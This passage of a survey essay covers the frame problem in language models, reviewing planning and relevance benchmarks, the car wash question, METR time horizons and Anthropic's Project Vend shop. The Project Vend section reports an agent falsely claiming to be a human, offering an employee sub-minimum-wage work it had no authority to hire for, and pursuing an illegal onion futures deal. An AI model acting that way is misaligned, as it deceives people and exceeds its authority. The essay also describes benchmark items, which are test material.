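Dennett also set a minimum standard for a robot that makes midnight snacks. It should be "surprised" if the mayonnaise has set like concrete or someone has glued the beer glass to the shelf, and to be surprised it must have expected something else. A language model has a numerical version of surprise for any text, because it assigns a probability to every possible next word. The less probable the actual word, the greater the surprise, and the first stage of training consists of reducing this surprise.

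The claim that language models have solved the frame problem appears mainly in informal discussion, and no prominent author seems to have defended it in print. The nearest published work is *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, which gives models the frame problem as a written prompt and so treats it as a task they might pass. The claim makes sense only for the wide problem, because the narrow problem was to find a concise set of formulas, and a model that answers correctly about the spoon hasn't produced any formulas.

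That difference is the basis for saying that language models have *bypassed* the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the logical frame problem doesn't come up in the daily work of AI researchers who don't use symbolic representations at all. Dreyfus hoped for something stronger, writing that AI based on Heidegger's ideas "shows why it doesn't occur" (quoted in Physics World's *why artifical intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together*). Neither was discussing language models, and the Encyclopedia's example is robots like the ones Brooks built.

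This position is correct for the narrow problem, because a system that doesn't prove anything doesn't need axioms for its proofs. The drawback is that a language model's answer that the gun is still loaded comes without a proof anyone can check. But Dreyfus's reason for thinking the wide problem wouldn't occur doesn't apply to language models. His ideal agent never has to pick out facts from a store, whereas a language model has to use the right parts of a long text.

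Language models may have moved the frame problem rather than solved it, since something must still determine what gets weight. Haselager and Van Rappard had already doubted that the small neural networks of the 1990s escaped it. The more specific claim, that replacing logic with language models has only moved the problem, seems so far to be confined to informal online discussion.

A text of 100,000 tokens contains about 5 billion pairs of tokens, and standard attention compares all of them in every layer. R2D1 ran out of time doing exhaustive comparisons like these, but modern hardware does them quickly in parallel. On this view, Fodor's claim that the space is too large to search is wrong for a text of this size.

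However, Dennett wanted a system that ignores most of what it knows, and softmax never gives any token a weight of exactly zero. Suppose one token scores 5 points higher than each of the others. Among 100 others, it gets about 60% of the weight. Among 100,000 others, it gets about 0.15%, and it would need a lead of about 12 points to get 60%. Softmax turns scores into weights, but the matrices learned in training determine whether the relevant token gets the high score.

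This position seems the most accurate of the three, although moving a problem can make it much easier. Chow complained that when heuristics worked in AI programs, a designer had already worked out what was relevant. Training now extracts much of this from human writing, much as Sperber and Wilson's account relied on evolution and learning to tune the human mind. Nobody can yet tell from the matrices whether they will pick out the right fact in a new case.

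### Scripts that nobody wrote

A language model was trained on accounts of millions of restaurant meals, so Dennett's objection to scripts might seem to apply to it. He thought that a program with a script can't recover gracefully when the world turns "perverse", and that a designer has to add a provision for that case and wait for the next one. People rely on stereotypes too, but they make their own and have a deeper understanding to fall back on. He added that nobody had a workable idea of how experience could guide the making of scripts.

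Training lets a language model learn from experience, at least if reading counts as experience. The model can also combine what it has learned about restaurants with what it has learned about floods, without anyone writing a script for a flooded restaurant. But it still depends partly on an outside designer, because its weights stay fixed in ordinary use. If it makes a mistake today, it will tend to repeat it tomorrow unless its developers retrain it or someone adds a correction to the text it reads.

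Language models can also follow a familiar pattern instead of a plain statement. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two models short lists of numbered statements and told them that later statements replace earlier ones. In one example, an early statement correctly names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one names Thomas Kyd. When the list contained the later statement and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. The researchers then replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated one. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, got 33 right, and the larger Qwen3-14B got 65. In all 50 errors, the models gave the outdated answer.

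These old answers often matched general knowledge, so the experiment can't separate trouble with outdated facts from a bias towards familiar ones, as Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge. For Dennett's objection, the second explanation is more interesting because he would have predicted it. Both models are far weaker than current ones, so the experiment is poor evidence of how often the error happens now.

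### One fact selecting the next

Shanahan and Baars thought a shared workspace could bring up the right information, and researchers have begun to test whether networks use one. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) describes a very small language model whose four modules can exchange information only through a workspace. One module reads who is holding each object, and another reads where each person is. Answering "Where is the football?" requires both, just as answering the question about the spoon requires one fact about the spoon and another about the cup.

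To find out how the modules used the workspace, the researchers swapped messages between two stories. In the first, Jeff is in the room with the football, and Bill is in the hospital. In the second, Bill is in the kitchen and has the football. The researchers ran the model on the first story but replaced the message about who has the football with the one from the second.

| What the receiving module might do | Predicted answer |
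|---|---|
| Ignore the new message | Room |
| Pass on a finished answer from the second story | Kitchen |
| Look up Bill in its own memory | Hospital |

In 97% of 2,048 such cases, the model gave the third kind of answer. The message worked by changing the receiving module's query. When He and Wu restored the original query and left the new message in place, the original answer came back in all but one case. When they changed only the query, the output matched the full swap in all but one case.

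In this model, one fact determines the next by changing what the network looks up. An index would get from your friend to the football result and then to the beer in the same way. The result held even when every module had a fixed and equal share of the broadcast, so competition for the workspace mattered less than Shanahan and Baars might have expected.

Building a workspace into a network doesn't ensure that the network will use it. In another of their designs, one module could read everything, and erasing the broadcast left 2,017 of 2,048 answers correct. The main experiment is also much narrower than Fodor's problem. Each story had four objects, four people and four places, and the type of question fixed which module would answer. In an ordinary pretrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a similar swap had a much weaker effect, raising the number of answers of the third kind from 12 to 71 out of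 128.

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, studied how models that take in both images and text select relevant concepts. They identified the words closest to a model's internal state at each layer, and found that the question the model was asked affected which concepts were easiest to read. During training, concepts became readable early, but models learned only later to reliably select the ones the question called for. Having a fact and using it at the right time are evidently separate abilities. Huang and Wang also cite earlier work in which a model answered a question about an image wrongly even though the information it needed was still readable inside it. Similarly, R1 had the fact about the bomb in its memory when it pulled out the wagon, but did not use it.

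### Notes that go stale

If the problem has moved, it should reappear wherever a language model depends on a store of sentences, as agents do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a "harness", a program that calls the model, runs its tools and manages its state. The model itself retains nothing between sessions, so agents keep notes and files and reread them later.

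Many programmers, for instance, keep a file of instructions for coding agents. If the file gives a command for running the tests and somebody renames that command, the instruction becomes false. The renaming does not update it, just as STRIPS's description of taking the cup did not mention the spoon. According to *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), edits to these files mostly add lines, and when researchers set up a conflict between an instruction and the code, agents followed the instruction. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) reports a study by Treude and Baltes, who call the problem "context rot" and found outdated references to code in 23% of 356 software projects.

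*Codified Context* (2026) describes at least two occasions on which outdated documents led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes. Its partial remedy is a program that uses a table of which documents cover which files, and warns the agent when a file has changed but its document hasn't. But the program can only catch dependencies that someone has thought to put in the table.

Notes about people are harder still, because the change may be indirect. In an example from Chao and colleagues, a user tells an assistant about cycling to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. The second remark doesn't contradict the first, but it makes cycling a bad suggestion for this week's commute. This is the ramification problem again. The best model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro from early 2026, identified an indirectly affected fact as out of date in 69% of cases when asked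 about it outright. When the question took the old fact for granted, for example by asking for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day", the figure fell to 14%. The model had the same conversation to draw on both times, so the drop came from the wording of the question.

(Some of their cases are less clear than the broken leg. In one, a user who lives in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat, and the assistant is meant to infer that the user has moved. The user might just be on holiday in Arizona.)

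Separate memory software didn't necessarily help. One such system, LightMem, retrieved the corresponding old entry 60.5% of the time when it received new information, but flagged only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update. Chao and colleagues therefore built a system in which, whenever something changes, a language model reviews the old entries that might be affected and marks each one to keep, retire, replace or treat as unknown. This raised the overall score of GPT-4o-mini, an older model, from 8.7% to 68%, above Gemini's 55.2%. It still did worse than Gemini on neutral requests, such as one for a commute plan.

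The language model in effect writes a delete list for each new event, as a STRIPS designer did by hand for each type of action. The system decides where to look partly by using a fixed scheme of areas of life and slots within them, and Chao and colleagues leave a version without such a scheme to future work. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026), a follow-up, added a step that repairs draft answers. This step raised the score on the same test from 0.686 to 0.736 but did not improve results on a harder set of cases.

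Ranking notes by relevance can't replace this work. *PACMI* (2026) points out that an outdated memory may still be highly relevant to the question, so a search will keep finding it. The note about cycling is what a search about the user's commute should return. Deleting it would also be a mistake, because in a few months the leg will have healed.

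## Tests of language models on change, persistence and relevance

An assistant that recommends cycling to someone with a broken leg may have missed the injury, or it may have registered it but failed to use that information. Controlled tests can separate these failures because the tester knows the right answer and can change one fact at a time. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are the strongest models with results on the tests described here. Newer models have overtaken both, so low scores reflect the state of models in mid-2026 and may not describe the best models now.

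### Keeping track of what changed

Many of these tests use small planning problems like the table of blocks. In a question from ActionReasoningBench, a 2025 collection that *ProRAC* uses, the problem is about crates and trucks. Slightly reworded and shortened, it goes like this:

- Before: crate 0 is on pallet 6 with nothing on top of it, and truck 2 is at depot 1.
- Action: truck 2 drives from depot 1 to depot 0.
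- Question: are all of these true? Crate 0 has something on top of it, crate 1 has something on top of it, hoist 1 is not available for work, and so on.

The answer is no, because driving a truck doesn't put anything on crate 0. A logician would need a frame axiom or a default to prove that.

A model can also get this right without keeping track of anything. One false claim makes the whole list false, so the model could be wrong about all the others. And since nobody touched crate 0, the model can copy the answer from the opening description. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) found signs that models do copy in this way, and addressed the problem by asking about people whose positions relative to each other had changed. But a test with questions only about changed facts wouldn't catch a model that wrongly changes other facts, so a fair test needs questions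 about both.

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, correctly answered 94.7% of questions about the results of actions in a blocks world with at most five actions. In problems about crates and trucks with up to 19 actions, it correctly answered 73.7% of questions about the whole state. *ProRAC*'s method, which works out the new state after each action in turn, raised this to 94.7%. These figures are now dated, and they are approximate because the researchers found many wrong answers in the ActionReasoningBench answer key and could correct only the ones they noticed.

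Some of the models' mistakes involved indirect effects. When a model moved a block from the top of another block to the table, it recorded that the moved block had nothing on it, but not that the block underneath was now clear too. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, sometimes invented extra preconditions and concluded that a possible action was impossible. These are individual examples, so they don't show which kind of mistake was most common.

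A better test of persistence makes the model write the answer itself. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) replaced the yes-or-no and multiple-choice planning questions of *ACPBench* (2024) with open ones. In its "progression" task, the model has to list what an action makes true and what it makes false, in effect the add and delete lists of STRIPS. The task therefore tests persistence as well as direct effects, since a model that lists an unchanged fact has made a mistake about persistence. With a few exceptions, the models tested scored below 65% on the benchmark's tasks.

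Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, ran the same questions on newer models that anyone can download. These are the scores of Qwen3.5-27B when it reasoned in writing before answering:

| What the model had to do | Correct |
|---|---|
| Find the first step in a plan that can't be carried out | 93.1% |
| List what an action makes true and false | 76.2% |
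| Work out which facts could ever become true | 56.9% |
| Name a fact that every successful plan must pass through | 53.8% |
| List every action that is possible now | 39.2% |
| Work out which actions could ever become possible | 6.9% |

The model was fairly good at following a single action and very poor at some questions about everything that might happen. Larger models were better at following actions but hardly better at exploring the possibilities. McCarthy and Hayes would have put much of that exploration on the heuristic side of their division, so a low score there isn't evidence of trouble with the frame problem. The score for following actions, called progression, does bear on the frame problem, but it leaves out indirect effects almost entirely because the rules of these planning problems state each action's effects outright.

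The form of the question made a large difference. The models' average accuracy on progression was 46% when they had to write the two lists, 83% when they chose from four options, and 85% when they answered yes or no. Guessing would give 25% and 50% on the last two, which accounts for part of the gap. So a high score on a multiple-choice test of persistence may mean only that the model can select a correct update from a list of options.

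Huang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to judge proposed answers from the models' internal states. On progression it was right 88% of the time, and in 45% of cases it was right when the model's own judgement was wrong. This fits the pattern of Dennett's R1, but it doesn't prove that the models "knew" the answer, because a classifier can pick up information that a model doesn't use.

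Blocks, crates and trucks are stock examples in planning research, and a model has probably read many descriptions of what each action does. Memorised rules would raise its score without making it any better at following unfamiliar ones. *From Word to World* (2025) gives some idea of how much familiarity matters. It tested how well models predict the next state of several simulated environments. In one for simple science experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 56.8% with no examples and 73.1% after seeing three. In a simulated online shop, where the next page could contain almost anything, models reached only the mid-50s with examples.

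Physical systems are better for testing indirect effects, because one change tends to cause others, as turning on the pump did in McIlraith's power plant. *MechReasoner* (September 2026) has 1,120 questions in qualitative physics, which describes a system in terms such as "rising" and "falling" instead of exact numbers. GPT-5.5 answered 60.9% correctly overall. It did best on questions about the consistency of states (79.7%) and worst on questions about what is necessary (23.1%). None of the six question categories isolates indirect effects.

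All nine models did worse on the more complex systems, and their combined accuracy fell from 23.7% in the simplest group to 8.7% in the most complex. An ordinary program that read the same prompts and applied the benchmark's published rules answered every question correctly. For a closed domain with known rules, then, the logicians' approach was still more reliable in September 2026 than the language models in this test. (A language model that wrote and ran such a program might do as well, but these models had to answer directly.)

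### The car wash question

The planning tests give the model the facts it needs and require it to work out what follows. A harder test of relevance omits the deciding fact. In February 2026, a question of this kind spread on social media. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed.

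Any of these models could have explained that a car wash needs a car, but that fact didn't affect the answer because the short distance suggested a familiar question about whether a trip is worth driving. This is the qualification problem from the user's side. Walking is a good plan unless it defeats the purpose of the trip, and nobody mentions that condition because it's obvious.

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a test from the same month in which only five of 53 models answered correctly across repeated trials. In Opper AI's undated poll of 35 models, *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 answered "walk" and 12 answered "drive".

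Small changes in the instructions can reverse the result. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of six conditions. With no instructions, its answer was never to drive. Its answer was to drive in 85% of trials when it was told to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering, but in only 30% when it was told about the car and where it was parked, without that structure. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested the same four-part instruction on the next version, Sonnet 4.6. The model was right in all 100 trials with the instruction alone, but in none of 20 trials when the instruction was placed inside one longer prompt and in 6 of 20 when it was placed inside another.

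A score on this one question therefore mostly measures performance on one wording. It is also a poor measure of any model that has had access to discussion of the question since February. Sonar Pro, a model that searches the web, gave the right answer in another Opper AI poll, but it had evidently looked up the test, because its explanation included the claim that models fail "the AI car wash test" by fixating on distance.

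Li and colleagues noticed a more basic flaw. A model can correctly answer "drive" either because it took the need for the car into account or because it always recommends driving. Asking whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card distinguishes the two, because that errand doesn't require the car. A model that still answers "drive" wasn't responding to the need for the car in the original question.

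They built 100 pairs of everyday questions on this principle. The two versions of a question differ by a few words at most, such as "lamp" in place of "couch", and the change reverses the answer that most people give. If p₁ is how often a model chooses the cautious option when the hidden condition applies, and p₂ is how often it chooses the same option when the condition doesn't apply, its selectivity is:

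S = p₁ − p₂

A model that always answers "drive" has p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 1, so its selectivity is 0, although it would get full marks on the original question.

| | Cautious when it should be (p₁) | Cautious when it needn't be (p₂) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
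| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

(The human figures are a little flattering, because the researchers kept only questions on which the raters mostly agreed.)

All ten models in the study applied a condition that wasn't there more often than they missed a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a real condition and would have come first on an ordinary test, but it came fourth on selectivity. Questions like the original, in which some object has to be at the destination, were the exception. The models chose the cautious option in 73% of those cases, compared with at least 92% for other kinds of condition. GPT-5.4 chose it in only 47%. In one such case, where someone needed new tyres fitted to their car across the street, the models said to drive 46% of the time on average.

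In another experiment, they measured how strongly seven downloadable models preferred "walk" to "drive" at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for the car wash and for a coffee shop. Every model's preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both errands, although distance should have made no difference for the car wash, where the car is needed. Needing the car only shifted the models' preferences towards driving at all distances. Six of the models recommended walking to a nearby car wash and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. GPT-OSS-120B recommended driving even to a nearby car wash, mainly because it barely favoured walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

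So these models used the relevant fact but gave it too little weight. One would expect this failure from a system that adds up many influences, as attention does, and it differs from R1's failure to consider the bomb at all. It is unclear whether the strongest models still work like this, since the experiment needed access to the models' internal probabilities.

The paired questions also cast doubt on the instructions that seemed to fix the problem. Li and colleagues tested three kinds of instruction on four models, including one that asked the model to list the conditions necessary to reach the goal. Only one of the twelve combinations improved selectivity, and only slightly. When GPT-5.4 listed conditions, it was about as good at noticing real ones as before and somewhat more likely to act on imaginary ones. All of Jo's trials used a question whose answer is "drive", so they can't show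 whether the instructions improved the model's reasoning or just made it favour driving.

Current models may do better on the original question because their training data includes discussion of it. Paired scoring only partly corrects for this, because the gift card version would expose a model that had memorised "drive" but not one trained on the whole set of pairs.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) is a larger and harder test. Its 1,145 questions ask for help with plans that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling an electric car at a petrol station, and include numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 managed 45.5%, and eight of the twelve models scored below 30%.

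These numbers are low partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. They tried drafts on a strong model, rewrote the ones it got right to make the trap harder to spot, and kept the ones that caused failures. They say the test isn't meant to estimate how often such mistakes happen in everyday use. Every plan in the test is also impossible, so a model that was quick to find fault with any request would do well. Li and colleagues identified the same weakness in the original question.

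GLM-5.1 identified the trap but continued with the impossible plan in 44% of cases, and avoided the trap in 27.1%. When Wu and colleagues later asked about the missing condition outside the task, models that had failed in this way could often supply the relevant knowledge. Chao and colleagues had found much the same with outdated facts.

*AdaPlanBench* tests how models plan 307 household tasks with hidden restrictions. A model learns of a restriction only when its plan breaks it, and must then revise the plan and remember the restriction. This is closer to Dennett's account of how people cope, by checking their progress and recovering from mistakes. The best of ten models scored 67.75%, and performance fell as restrictions accumulated, which suggests that models had difficulty sticking to earlier corrections as well as thinking of them.

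### Adding details that don't matter

A test can instead add a detail that should make no difference. For example, a sum about the price of six mugs might mention that two are blue. An early study of this kind was *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, by Freda Shi and others in 2023. As of 2026, the results depend heavily on what kind of detail the tester adds.

Simply adding irrelevant text seems to do little harm. In one version of their questions, Li and colleagues added a clause irrelevant to the decision, such as a mention of the couch's light grey cover. Across the ten models, this changed the average choice by about two percentage points at most. Huang and colleagues padded planning questions with irrelevant text, and accuracy did not change.

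When Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B a faulty list of the states that a planning problem could reach, its accuracy on questions about those states fell by 22.8 percentage points, to 35.8%. A complete and correct list raised it by about 13 points. The faulty list was false evidence about the question asked, not irrelevant material, and a careful person without time to check it might be misled too.

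The hardest cases involve details that look relevant but aren't. In the test by Wu and colleagues, models avoided the trap less often when a question contained more irrelevant figures. This is only a correlation, because the figures weren't chosen at random and questions with more of them may have been harder in other ways. Still, it's plausible that the figures contributed to the errors, since a distance or a price makes an impossible plan look like an ordinary calculation. The 50 metres in the car wash question has this effect, whereas the colour of a couch doesn't suggest a calculation.

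These language models easily dismiss things like the colour of the walls, which Dennett's R2D1 spent all its time doing. They have trouble with details that usually matter but happen not to matter in a particular case, and no general list of things to ignore could cover those.

Rewording would probably affect these results more than memorisation would. A model that has seen a puzzle before can ignore an added clause by recalling the answer, so an unchanged score on a well-known puzzle is weak evidence of good judgement. The pairs Li and colleagues wrote were new to the models, which makes their small effect more convincing.

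### Asking a model what it would ignore

Shoko Oka's June 2025 study, *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested relevance most directly, by asking models to say what was relevant. The prompt makes the model a city guide and lists ten facts about the city, including that children are playing in a square, a shopping mall is giving away ice cream, mimosa is in bloom in a park, trains are running late, and an apartment building could collapse at any moment. A visitor wants to go to the library. The model has to decide which facts affect the route and which it can ignore, and then suggest a route.

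The prompt then adds that construction has closed the path near the café and that the visitor wants to take a train to a museum after the library. This is the best part of the design because the late trains, which didn't matter when the visitor was going only to the library, now do. A good answer therefore has to revise its earlier judgement that they were irrelevant.

Thirteen models, one of them a compressed copy of another, answered five times each. GPT-4o marked the answers out of 60, giving up to ten points for each of six qualities, such as selecting the relevant information, adapting to the update and explaining the decision clearly. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The other nine, all small downloadable models, scored between 0 and 28. Oka concluded that some models "may be acquiring capacities sufficient" to give meaningful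 and stable responses to these problems.

The scores are hard to interpret. GPT-4o marked its own answers as well as the other models', and it could still favor its own style with the models' names hidden. The prompt doesn't say where the library, the café or the station is, so nobody could check whether a route was good, and the marks must depend largely on how sensible the explanation sounded. The models tested are also long out of date. A current model would very likely score near the top, especially if its training data included the prompt, which Oka published in full.

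We would still learn little about the wide frame problem from a high score, because the hardest part is already done in the prompt, which reduces a city to ten facts, lists them all and states that some can be ignored. Labelling the items one by one, which is R2D1's method, works here only because the list is so short. In ordinary life nobody supplies a list, and a person giving directions doesn't decide to ignore the mimosa because they never think of it in the first place.

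When a model describes what it would ignore, it shows that it can judge relevance when asked, which the smallest models in the study could not do. Saying the right thing first can also change what a model does next, as it seemed to when Jo had Claude set out its task before answering. But a good description doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since GLM-5.1 described the trap correctly hundreds of times and then failed to avoid it.

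The same scenario could provide much better evidence with a few changes. An experimenter could scatter the ten facts through a long conversation, supply a map, and ask only for directions, leaving the fact about the unstable building out of half of the conversations. A model that uses the fact will avoid the building's street when the fact is included and, if that street is on the shortest route, take it when the fact is left out. Removing the fact about the mimosa should not change the model's route.

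## What agents do in open environments

The car wash and city guide tests each consisted of one or two prompts, whereas a language-model agent acts, sees the result and acts again, sometimes for weeks and perhaps without anyone ever pointing out the facts it needs.

### Long software tasks

The best-known measurements of agents come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models had reached a "time horizon" of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. It also found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase in a year.

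The 27 hours is a measure of how hard the tasks are, not of how long the agent works. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, first timed people with relevant expertise on each task and then gave the same tasks to the models. Models generally succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. In the original method, the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person time t is roughly:

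P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the model's time horizon, and β measures how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives horizons for 80% success, which are shorter. For example, if h is 27 hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a person about 6 hours 45 minutes.

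In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had few very long tasks, and METR had often estimated how long those would take a person instead of timing someone.

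The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. However, a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

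These tasks largely involve software, and a program can check each answer, so developers can train models on them intensively. Epoch AI, a research group, found that recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

Checkable answers also make side effects easier to handle. Suppose an agent changes how a program writes dates, and this breaks the billing code in another file. With STRIPS, a designer would have had to foresee that. The agent can run the tests, see that billing has failed, and fix it. Dennett thought people avoid disaster partly by checking their progress often. But a kitchen has no tests to run, and an agent there might not find out that a spoon was missing until someone wanted it.

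Software projects are still much less tidy than the table of blocks. A project may have thousands of files, and the agent has to find the few that matter to a change. Long time horizons are therefore evidence that agents can find relevant facts in a large body of material. Code is a favourable case, though, because a function's name appears wherever other code uses it, so a simple search will find those places.

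Models do less well when success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of METR's tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving at designing evaluations, and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 rate as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

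The gap may also be large in ordinary office work. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons from inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons estimated from the same models' benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because one set of horizons is extrapolated and the two sets involve different work. Even a much smaller gap would make 27 hours a poor guide to what an agent can do in an office.

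### A shop in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a first trial in which a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic worked on the project with Andon Labs, an AI safety company. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was instructed to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. In a post about the project, the programmer Simon Willison lists some of the agent's tools, including notes, web search and a way to talk to customers through the office's messaging system.

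Claudius lost money. Employees talked it into selling things, especially tungsten cubes, well below cost. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

In December 2025 Anthropic reported on a second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius became much better at finding products, setting prices and completing sales. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

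The newer models probably account for some of the improvement, but Anthropic changed several other things too. It gave Claudius a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser, and a tool for setting reminders. The inventory now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item. Claudius was also required to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Earlier, it had tended to promise a low price and fast delivery. Anthropic counted such procedures among the most effective changes and compared them to a business's institutional memory.

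In several of these changes, a person worked out what matters and put it where the agent would use it. An agent that is shown the purchase price doesn't have to realise that it should look it up. This is sensible, and human businesses do it too, but it means we can't credit all of the improvement to the models getting better at judging what is relevant.

The remaining mistakes mostly involved things that no procedure covered.

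| What the agents did | What they overlooked |
|---|---|
| Prepared to fix the price of onions months ahead | A US law from 1958 bans such contracts |
| Planned to message shoplifters and demand payment | Nobody knew who the shoplifters were |
| Offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the shop | This was below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone |

An engineer asked the agent Claudius about buying a large quantity of onions in January at a price agreed now. A second agent, Seymour Cash, which Anthropic had installed as Claudius's manager, strongly supported the idea and proposed 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, or $260 in all. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January, and the two sides would settle the difference between the agreed price and the market price. Cash cancelled the plan after another employee told the agents about the Onion Futures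 Act.

Most human shopkeepers wouldn't have known about this law either, but it is a well-known oddity, and the model behind both agents had very likely come across it in training. If so, the agents had the relevant fact and didn't use it, like R1 with the bomb. The law shouldn't have been hard to find, since the request mentioned both onions and a price fixed in advance, and a web search for the two would probably have brought it up. Anthropic doesn't report asking the model about the law separately, so we can't rule out simple ignorance.

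Other problems had less to do with relevance. Anthropic suspects that many of them came from training the models to be helpful, which made them behave like a friend who wants to be nice. Cash, the manager, was meant to stop this. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price of the item. Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to go easy on a customer, but granted about eight times as many. The people who introduced Cash also overlooked a side effect, which was that leniency would move from discounts to refunds.

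The customers also tried to trick the shop more than an ordinary shop's customers would. Many were Anthropic employees who enjoyed doing so, and when they began to lose interest, Anthropic handed the shop to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who also found ways to get things for free.

Simulated businesses avoid such complications and make it easier to compare models, because each model can face the same market. Andon Labs runs one such simulation, called Vending-Bench. Anthropic thinks simulations like this "only get you so far", partly because real customers surprise models in many more ways. Someone also has to program the simulated market, and they won't include a law they haven't heard of, such as the Onion Futures Act.

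The agents in the office ran on models from 2025. Current models would probably do better, but their training data would also be more likely to include accounts of the onions.

### Choosing what to write down

People gave Claudius a job and places to keep the records it needed. The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, October 2025) had much more freedom, choosing its own tasks and deciding what to remember. It could list, read and write files. At the end of each run, the agent lost its record of what it had done, except for what it had chosen to save in a long-term memory file.

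Within a single run, the agent could be resourceful. When the researchers asked it to find the program that answers user queries and say what the next query would be, it listed the files, opened the main one without being told which file mattered, found the queries stored there in order, and gave the right one. It was much less reliable when a request was vague, and sometimes gave up too early or didn't explore enough.

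The agent's main trouble was keeping information from one run to the next. Sometimes it didn't record that it had finished a task, and sometimes it saved the result but not what the task had been. In both cases, it chose the same task again in the next run. When a user asked for more novel tasks, it adjusted its next choice sensibly but didn't save the request, so the feedback was soon lost. If the instructions encouraged it to explore, it often got stuck reading the same files over and over.

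Deciding what to save is a difficult form of the wide frame problem because the agent has to guess what will be relevant to a task that nobody has set yet. An agent answering a question can at least compare what it knows with the question. The best remedy in the study was to tell the agent to always save the task, what it did, and the outcome. This worked because a person had decided beforehand what would matter, as with the inventory that always showed the purchase price.

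Nachkov and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, a very small model, and described what they observed without counting how often each failure occurred. Their study is a useful list of ways agents can fail, but it provides little evidence of how often a good agent would fail now.

Later agents do better in some respects. They can complete software tasks that take a person a day, which would be very hard for an agent that kept forgetting what it had just done. But this is progress within a single task set by someone else, and even the small model was fairly good at such tasks. METR's evaluation-design test is closer to choosing a worthwhile task, and newer models have improved on it from clearly inadequate to borderline. The evidence about memory is less encouraging. In the 2026 test by Chao and colleagues, even the best model still often relied on facts that a later remark had made out of date.

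### Voting rules

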